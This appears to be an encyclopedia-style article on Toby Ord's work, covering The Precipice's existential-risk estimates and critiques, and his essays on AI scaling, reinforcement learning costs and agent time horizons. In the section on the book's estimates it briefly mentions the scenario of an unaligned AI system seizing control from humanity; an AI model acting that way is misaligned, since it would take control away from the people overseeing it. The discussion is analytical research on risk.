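# Toby Ord's website: The Precipice and his essays on AI scaling

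## 2020 to 2024: The Precipice and the writing on existential risk

Toby Ord is an Australian philosopher at the University of Oxford who works on ethics and the long-term future of humanity. He is best known for *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His personal website holds his essays and talks. Since January 2025, most of the new essays have been about artificial intelligence. They discuss what AI companies get for each increase in computing power, who pays for it, and what this means for regulation and planning.

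Ord is a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to its profile of him, *Dr Toby Ord*, he also sits on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI and has advised the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the UK Prime Minister's Office. He previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His first subject was global poverty. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Ord recalls that he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. It began with 23 people, and more than 10,000 have since joined. Ord also helped start effective altruism, a wider movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can.

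The site's Writing page covers varied subjects. In one piece, Ord shows that in a two-candidate election with n voters, where the underdog has a chance p of winning, a single vote has at least a 2p/n chance of deciding the result. Another is his eulogy for Peter Eckersley, a friend who worked on internet privacy and security. Many of the essays also appear elsewhere, some as preprints on arXiv and some at Forethought, a research organisation where Ord is an affiliate. An essay's date can differ between sites. Forethought's *Toby Ord* page dates "The Scaling Paradox", the first of the essays on AI and computing power, to January 2025, but Ord posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum only on 30 January 2026. Six more followed there three days later, so most of a year's work reached the forum within days.

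### The argument of the book

Ord defines existential risks as risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse from which civilisation could never recover or a dystopia with no way out would also qualify. A war or plague that killed most people alive would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

He argues that existential risk matters because that potential might be so large. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has had 200,000, which is like being sixteen in an eighty-year life. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, long enough for trillions of human lives, and Ord sees no fundamental obstacle to settling other stars as well. He also thinks life could become far better than it is now. An existential catastrophe would destroy this potential, and societies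 cannot learn to prevent one by trial and error because humanity would not recover from the first.

Ord dates the period of heightened existential risk from the first atomic bomb. He gives the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 a 10 to 50% chance of having escalated to nuclear war, partly because of facts that emerged decades later. Soviet forces on Cuba had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons for use against an American invasion fleet, and the American leaders weighing an invasion did not know this. He thinks the chance that the crisis would have ended humanity was smaller, since even a full nuclear war might well not do that. He guesses that existential risk was about 1 in 100 over the twentieth century and puts it at 1 in 6 for this century.

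At that level of risk, humanity would have slightly worse than even odds of getting through four centuries, and about a 16% chance of getting through ten. So Ord expects this period, which he calls the Precipice, to end within a few centuries, either in catastrophe or because people reduce the risk and keep it low. His strategy, as summarized by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, starts with reaching this lasting low level of risk, called "existential security". Humanity would then take time to work out what kind of future it wants.

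Nearly all of the 1 in 6 comes from human activity, and the argument for this is the most solid part of the book. Ord explained it in *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, an interview published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris in 2020. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes carried a 1% risk of extinction in each, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. At 1 in 1,000 per century it would be about 14%, and at 1 in 10,000 about 82%. The record is therefore very hard to reconcile with a large natural risk from any hazard, including undiscovered ones. The typical lifespan of a mammal species, 10,000 centuries, suggests a risk near the low end, and Ord settles on about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural causes combined. The record can't show that the risk is similarly low for nuclear weapons, which have existed for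 less than one of the 2,000 centuries, or for future technologies. It is also more direct evidence about extinction than about collapse or dystopia.

### The estimates

The book's figures are for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human interests) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
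| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

Combining the rows as if they were independent gives about 18%, which is consistent with the total. AI accounts for more than half of the total.

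These estimates are degrees of belief rather than observed frequencies, because none of the events has ever happened. Ord offers them as best guesses that he would revise on new evidence. He gives numbers because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. The caption to his table, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, adds that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". A reader's comment there points out that rounding to the nearest power of ten produces about the same margin, since the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is the square root of ten, roughly 3.2. The post describes even that margin as surprisingly narrow for such a subject, which seems fair. The estimates also account for the efforts Ord expects people to make against the risks, and he would have set them substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

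Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that he reaches the 10% figure for AI by multiplying two estimates. He gives about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and then a 20% chance that humanity fails to come through the transition in charge of its own future. This breakdown lets a sceptic say which estimate they dispute. The book's main scenario is a system that seizes control. Ord also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and deliberate misuse, but he doesn't say whether the 10% includes them.

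Ord estimates that the existential risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times that from natural ones. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host helps them only incidentally. A weapons programme or a cult bent on human extinction could aim directly for mass death. Ord attributes little of the engineered risk to well-meaning laboratory research, because an escaped strain would probably not differ enough from its wild relatives to kill everyone.

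### Two criticisms

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts high estimates of existential risk for the sake of argument. He extends a model that Ord built with Thomas Adamczewski and finds that such pessimism tends to weaken the case for working on existential risk.

In the simplest version of the argument, each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. At a constant risk of r, humanity lasts 1/r centuries on average, so survival is worth v/r. Multiplying the two gives a gain of f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 6,000, and even eliminating it is worth only one century. If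 centuries grow steadily in value (v, 2v, 3v and so on), the gain becomes f × v/r, according to a short version of the argument on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre. Halving a 1 in 6 risk is then worth 3v, while halving a 1 in 600 risk is worth 300v. A pessimist about the risk has less to gain from halving it because the future being saved is likely to be short.

Ord's reply, already in the book, is that the risk will not stay constant. Suppose it is 1 in 6 this century and falls to 1 in 10,000 afterwards. Surviving this century then secures about 10,000 centuries, and halving this century's risk is worth roughly 830v. Under these assumptions, a higher risk today makes reducing it more valuable. The value of this work therefore depends heavily on whether the dangerous period, the "time of perils" in Thorstad's title, will give way to a very safe one. Thorstad doubts that it will.

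Defenders of Ord answer that his case doesn't require certainty about reaching lasting safety. If the chance is 50%, the value falls only from 830v to about 415v. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of the paper, raises a different objection. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would make survival over ten billion years practically impossible, so the model builds in a strong claim about the far future. A later forum critique, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, concludes that Thorstad's argument fails. The defenders' arithmetic seems right, but Thorstad has shown that Ord's case depends on the premise that humanity will reach lasting safety. Ord's support for that premise is thin. He argues that people cause these risks and so can reduce them, which shows that a safe future is possible but not how likely it is.

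The other criticism is that Ord's numbers are too high. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters (generalists with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions) and specialists in each risk made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, with 0.38% from AI. The specialists' medians were 6% and 3%. Some of the gap between these figures and Ord's arises because the tournament's extinction question left out collapse and dystopia and covered a period ending about twenty years sooner. Those differences can hardly explain why Ord's estimate for AI is 26 times the superforecasters'.

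In 2025 the institute reviewed the tournament questions that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Ord can cite this against the superforecasters' low AI figure, but it is limited evidence, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI arrives and right that it won't kill everyone. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a more general criticism, which, if it is correct, rules out relying on 0.38% as well as 10%. Any ranking built from noisy guesses is also subject to a selection effect, since the threat ranked highest is likely to be one whose risk was overestimated. Ord's fallback is that the exact figure matters less than it seems, as he would still call the risk a key global priority at 1 in 100.

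### What had changed by 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed the four risks that get the most attention. He gave no new numbers, because the old ones were rounded, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed.

Climate risk fell because the worst cases became less likely. Many of the direst predictions assume a path of emissions called RCP 8.5, but actual emissions are heading between the lower two of the four standard paths. The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring. The old range of 1.5 to 4.5°C had stood for forty years and left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher figure. The new range is 2.5 to 4°C,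 with 95% confidence that the figure is below 5°C. Ord notes that people lowered the risk by cutting emissions, whereas climate sensitivity itself hasn't changed and scientists have only learned more about it.

Writing about nuclear war in The Precipice, Ord had said that a great-power war within the decade seemed "almost unthinkable". Russia then invaded Ukraine. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed. The loss of the treaty may matter most for Ord's estimate of nuclear risk. He had kept that estimate low partly because nobody had found a scientific pathway from a war with today's arsenals to human extinction, and he now expected the arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot.

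Covid tested some of the book's assumptions, though it was not an existential risk. Ord had thought humanity would unite against a clear and present danger, but it did so for only a few months before splitting along the usual political lines. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control disappointed him, and so did later spending on biodefence. The vaccines were a good surprise. By his account, the previous record for developing one was ten years, and several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. He was also hopeful about germicidal ultraviolet light, better air filtration, and sequencing all the genetic material in a sample to spot unknown pathogens, since these work against any germ and require little from the public. But he thought chatbots might increase the number of people able to engineer a pathogen.

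Ord's account of AI changed the most. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-players like AlphaGo, trained to beat any opponent, and he feared a system of that kind with the wrong goals. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which produce text and are not inherently agents. Their training data included a great deal about human values, so the problem had shifted from telling a machine what people care about to making it care. Ord thought that learning from human writing might quickly raise their abilities to the human level, but no further unless developers found a new approach. He saw it as a bad sign that the race had spread from a few laboratories to the largest companies on Earth. But governments had begun to take the risk seriously, with 28 countries and the EU signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023.

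The comfort Ord took from language models is less justified now. Developers found another approach, reinforcement learning on top of the text training, and used it to turn language models into agents. Ord has since spent much of his time studying those agents.

### Two essays on progress and extinction

Later in 2024, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord examined how the possibility of extinction affects ordinary economic arguments for progress. He imagines a burst of effort that puts all of civilisation (science, wealth, institutions, morals) a year ahead of where it would have been. If life generally improves over time, every later year is then a bit better, which looks like a lasting gain.

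Advancing progress by a year is a gain only if the date of humanity's end stays the same. If that date is fixed, say by an asteroid, people skip one year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, much higher quality. But if progress itself brings the end, through some technology that destroys its inventors soon after they discover it, the end also comes a year sooner. People then live through the same sequence of years minus the first one, so the total value of those years goes down.

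Ord does not claim to know which case is real, and he says he is not arguing against progress. He also offers an argument in its favor. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, speeding up gains the value of nine present years if the end is fixed and loses the value of one if the end moves. Speeding up is therefore worth it on average as long as the chance of a fixed end is above 10%. He complains that historians and economists who praise progress almost never raise the question, and that evidence about how much better life has become can't settle it. He is more comfortable with advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as moral and institutional progress before dangerous technology.

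The companion essay, *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, starts from a paper by the economist Charles Jones on whether the benefits of advanced AI could justify a risk of extinction. Questions about the far future are usually hard to settle because people disagree about the discount rate, the rate at which benefits count for less merely because they come later. Philosophers mostly favour zero, while economists often use something like 1% a year. At 1%, damage that begins in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts for less than one year of the same damage today. But the discount rate cancels out in Jones's main model, and Ord shows that this happens quite generally.

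Let u(t) be the quality of life of a representative person at time t, n(t) the population and d(t) the discount factor. The value of the future is

V = ∫ d(t) · n(t) · u(t) dt.

Now take a technology that multiplies quality of life by k at every future time. The k comes outside the integral, so the future is worth kV. If humanity survives the technology's development with probability s, and extinction is worth zero, the gamble has an expected value of s · k · V. It breaks even with the status quo when skV = V, which means

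s = 1/k.

The answer does not depend on the discount rate or the size of the population. It also does not depend on any later risk of extinction, provided the technology leaves that risk unchanged.

If a technology makes life ten times better, k = 10 and the break-even chance of survival is 1 in 10, so it would be worth taking a 90% risk of extinction to get it. Ord finds this "a little disconcerting". The result is partly true by definition, because calling a life ten times as good means that one would accept such odds for it. It also depends on maximising expected value, which a person might well refuse to do when everyone's life is at stake.

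Ord argues that none of this justifies haste, because the formula compares developing the technology with never having it, and those are rarely the only options. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but that doesn't make it a good price when the shop next door charges one dollar. Most people who worry about AI want developers to go more slowly and carefully, and few ask them to give it up forever. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 10, population and present quality of life are constant, and waiting would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. At a 1% discount rate, a delay of up to about thirteen years is worth it. With no discounting, the acceptable delay is up to an eighth of humanity's whole remaining future. Ord concedes that the discount rate therefore matters again when deciding how long to wait.

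### How a language model is trained and run

Ord's essays from 2025 on are about the cost of improving language models, and readers need some knowledge of how developers build them. The first and usually largest stage is pre-training, in which the model reads a vast body of text, on the order of a trillion words by Ord's 2024 figure, and learns to predict the next token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, and the developer's software rewards it when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to use methods that work. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. A model can reason at length before it answers, and every token of that reasoning takes more calculation. Engineers measure the amount of calculation in all three, called compute, in floating-point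 operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer pays for training compute once but pays for inference compute every time the model answers a question.

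## 2025: what AI companies get for more computing power

Developers judge pre-training by a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, smooth curves showing how the loss falls as developers add compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has said that these laws led him to build ever larger models. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought, Ord argued from the same curves that the returns were very poor.

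### A million times the compute

On the first of OpenAI's charts, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows by a factor of a million. Ord defines accuracy, a, as the reciprocal of the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. If C is the compute, OpenAI's law becomes

a ∝ C^(1/20), or equivalently C = k · a^20,

where k is a constant. Doubling the accuracy takes 2^20 times the compute, which is 1,048,576. The exponent is 11 for data and 13 for parameters, so the same improvement takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters, provided nothing else is holding the model back.

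The charts make the returns look much better than this because both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Any power law is a straight line on such axes, whatever its exponent. The axes were also cropped and stretched until each line ran from corner to corner, with the horizontal axis covering many orders of magnitude and the vertical axis only about half of one. The steepness of the line is therefore uninformative, and a reader has to check the numbers on the axes.

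How bad the scaling looks depends partly on Ord's choice of measure. Loss is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. A millionfold increase in compute halved the loss from 6 to 3, but it cut perplexity from about 400 to about 20. Text is also partly unpredictable, so no model could bring the loss to zero. That floor would explain why the curve in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study flattens out faster than a power law would, which Ord counts as further bad news.

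The second part of his argument doesn't depend on the measure. People noticed a clear improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but each step multiplied the compute by about 70. In most fields, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a noticeable improvement. Better algorithms help less than one might hope, because they make k smaller but leave the exponent at 20. Ord cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, while developers increase the compute by a factor of 4.

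Ord thinks the people who knew these laws best invested so much because they had a great deal of room to spend more. The largest training runs were still so cheap that a big company could pay for one thousands of times larger, which might produce a system able to do more than half of all human labour. Progress can then be fast each year even if each dollar buys little of it. Revenue may also grow much faster than accuracy, since a slightly more accurate model might be able to do a whole job that its predecessor could not. If profits from each model pay for the next, a company can continue until it runs short of power, chips or data, or until its models are good enough to improve themselves. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the industry had halved the error once by using a million times the compute, that it would need a million times more for the next halving, and that "probably it's game over"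 at the one after that.

### Paying at the point of use

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the company's first reasoning model, a kind of model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI announced it with a chart showing that its scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose in a straight line as it did more computing per question. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also at Forethought, Ord pointed out that only the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each further percentage point multiplied the computing required by a constant factor. Other researchers had got similar lines by brute force, running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. Ord guessed that o1 did better than that, but he couldn't tell from the chart.

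He then applied this to a widely discussed result. A preview of o3, the successor to o1, scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, where o1 had scored 32%. But OpenAI had tuned o3 for the test, and it used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest setting of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord assumed that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given result by a factor of 4 each year. At that rate, o3 would take about five years to close the 1,000-fold gap with the human price, and his best guess was less than six. He concluded that OpenAI had given a glimpse of 2030, and that people were mistaking five years of progress for three months of progress.

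In April 2025 Ord (2025) noted on Twitter that the estimated cost of o3's cheaper setting had been revised from $20 a puzzle to $200, so the estimate for the expensive setting had presumably gone from $3,000 to $30,000. If costs fall fourfold each year, as he assumed, this tenfold increase adds about 20 months to his original estimate of five or six years for closing the gap. But the rate he assumed now looks too slow. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that costs fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the original gap would close in less than five years.

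### One bit at a time

By the autumn of 2025, Ord believed that pre-training had stalled. OpenAI had scaled it up another tenfold after GPT-4 to make GPT-4.5, then quietly retired that model. AI companies had moved on to reinforcement learning (RL), and Ord wrote three essays about what they were gaining from it.

The first, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is about how much a model can learn from each unit of compute. In pre-training, the model predicts a token and immediately receives the right one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the right token contains at most about 16 bits of information. Late in training, when the model can already predict much of the text, the right token contains about 3 bits. In RL on a problem with a checkable answer, the model writes a whole chain of reasoning before it receives any feedback, which is only whether it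 succeeded. That feedback contains at most one bit, if the model had an even chance of success, and about half a bit if it was 90% likely to succeed.

The first version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem. At one bit per roughly 10,000 tokens, RL provides about 0.0001 bits per token, roughly a thirty-thousandth of what late pre-training provides, and even less on longer tasks. Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour or two, so RL on those tasks provides something like a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same compute.

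Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that training might fall short of them in either case. Developers can also give partial credit, and a bit that tells the model whether its method worked may be worth more than several bits about the wording of a blog comment. The argument also doesn't fully explain why RL scales badly. A constant disadvantage, even a millionfold one, multiplies the compute needed for every improvement but doesn't change the slope of the curve. For the curve to flatten, RL has to become less informative as training goes on. That may well happen, because models learn to write longer chains of reasoning, but counting bits doesn't show by how much.

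Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. DeepMind's older RL systems became superhuman at Go or at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Pre-training covered everything from particle physics to fan fiction, so a model that scored better on one subject tended to have improved on untested subjects too. Ord expects such scores to become a weaker sign of broad progress as developers rely more on RL.

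### Better training or longer thinking?

Reinforcement learning improves a model in two ways. It makes the model better at a given length of reasoning, and it teaches the model to use much longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, dated 3 October 2025, Ord tried to separate these two effects.

Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model it had started from. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them, and checked how far below that line Sonnet 3.5 fell at its own, shorter length. He attributed that gap to RL training and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

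| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (contest mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder contest mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH the longer reasoning ran to about 30 times as many tokens, and so cost about 30 times as much per question.

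If Anthropic had improved the base model before applying RL, RL's true contribution would be even smaller, which would strengthen Ord's case. The straight-line assumption is weaker. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the real trend must curve, and Ord concedes that using a straight line inflates the 92%. He says that longer reasoning still contributes much more than RL when the line is curved. The comparison also covers only one pair of models from one company, at the very start of the RL era.

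I would add only one qualification about cause.

The split shows who pays and when, but not what caused the gain. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and its successor learned to do so through RL.

### The price of more RL

The third essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, followed on 20 October. Ord went back to the o1 announcement, whose second panel plotted AIME scores against the compute OpenAI used for RL. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of both panels, but Ord could tell that each covered about two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude, so 10,000x more RL compute raises the score as much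 as 100x more inference compute, and 10x more RL compute raises it as much as about 3x more inference compute.

A chart from the launch of o3 shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning (RL). Ord estimates that o3 had ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it.

Ord compares RL with pre-training by starting from the roughly 100x increase in pre-training compute between one numbered GPT and the next. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching a 100x increase in training takes about 1,000x more inference. He then doubles the orders of magnitude, from three to six, to get 1,000,000x more RL for one GPT-sized step. He calls this an educated guess, and it depends on two rough conversions.

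Scaling up RL had still added little to the total computing power used in training, because RL started from almost nothing. Suppose pre-training uses 1 unit of computing power and RL uses 0.01. Ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, an increase of about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. The one after that raises it to 101. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached equal computing power for RL and pre-training in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, companies would have to get most further gains from longer reasoning.

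Epoch AI accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000x figure, which Ord read off a few points on a chart without numbers. The slope also varies with the training method. In one paper on RL scaling laws, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost.

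This objection matters a lot for the rule but less for the conclusion. If a better method doubled the slope, RL would scale as well as inference, and a GPT-sized step would take 1,000x more RL instead of 1,000,000x. But a company already spending as much on RL as on pre-training would still see its total training cost rise about 500-fold. Ord seems right that no company could soon afford a whole step that way, unless its methods improved much more than this.

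A different reply, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, concerns what counts as inference scaling. If a model uses more tokens because it is now doing work that would take a human a day, its cost per task can rise without it becoming worse value, just as a person takes longer over a bigger job.

### What happened in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, which confirmed that its pre-training had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still improved a great deal over that period. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and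 that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Then the loss began to fall again. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026).

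Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI used only a small amount of test text. gw (2026) offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem, and then released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the stall was partly specific to OpenAI, and the rapid fall may not happen again.

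The fall also may not have come from compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. So OpenAI's curve can't show whether the returns to compute have improved, which was Ord's original question.

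Two broad measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend to match the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a follow-up note in which METR tries to explain this. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model can be better at predicting text but gain less from thinking for longer, so the two kinds of progress that Ord separated do not have to improve together.

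Ord argued that growing compute would drive AI progress less strongly, which he took as a reason to expect less progress than one otherwise would. He made no firm forecast for progress as a whole and left readers to judge other influences, such as AI improving itself. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. That would be consistent with Ord's claim, since returns to compute can weaken while something else speeds up progress.

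The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a cause that counts more against Ord's argument. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI. If so, RL was still producing large gains at a leading company when Ord was writing that the gains that took little compute were nearly over.

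## May 2025 to 2026: how long AI agents can work, and at what cost

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step using tools such as a code editor and a command line. In March 2025 METR proposed measuring agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. Ord has written three essays on the results, two about why agents fail at longer tasks and one about how much their work costs.

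### The time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script from a list of four files takes a person about 3 seconds. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes about 8 hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. Professionals with an average of five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, and METR defined a task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, it had only its researchers' estimates. Each agent tried each task about eight times.

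Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fitted a curve to each agent's results, known as a log-logistic:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply p falls as t increases. The 50% time horizon is h, since p is one half when t = h. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

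The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people who are new to the work, and agents usually finish much faster. On some of METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. Software graded all the tasks. Agents did worse on the messier ones, and real jobs are often messy in the same way.

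METR also calculated 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Ord tried to explain the size of that gap, which METR had not done.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, dated 7 May 2025, Ord used survival analysis to explain why an agent could do an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, which might seem to be just two 8-hour tasks in a row. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far.

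Suppose an agent's hazard rate is a constant λ for each minute that the task would take a person. The chance of getting through a very short stretch dt is then 1 − λ·dt, and multiplying these chances over the whole task gives

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h).

The time horizon h is here a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success (S(2t) = S(t)²). An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

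If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at any other success rate q is h · ln(q)/ln(0.5). Ord also calculated how long each horizon would take to reach the length of today's 50% horizon if all of them double every seven months.

| Success rate | Horizon, compared with the 50% horizon | Time to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | about 1/3 | about 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | about 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | about 4 years |
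| 99.9% | about 1/700 | about 6 years |

By eye, this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter fewer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is a quarter rather than the third that this curve implies, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

One would expect a constant hazard rate if a task were a long chain of subtasks and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". Kwa and colleagues read through 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and their findings suggest that this was changing. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its failed runs, but o1 did so in only 2. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

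People did better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant hazard rate would give them 6.25% at 12 hours, but the correct figure is about 0.4%, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. Perhaps people are better than AI agents at fixing their mistakes. Ord pointed out that the data also mixed people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

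### The correction

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis. In terms of the 50% horizon it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k = 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human figure.

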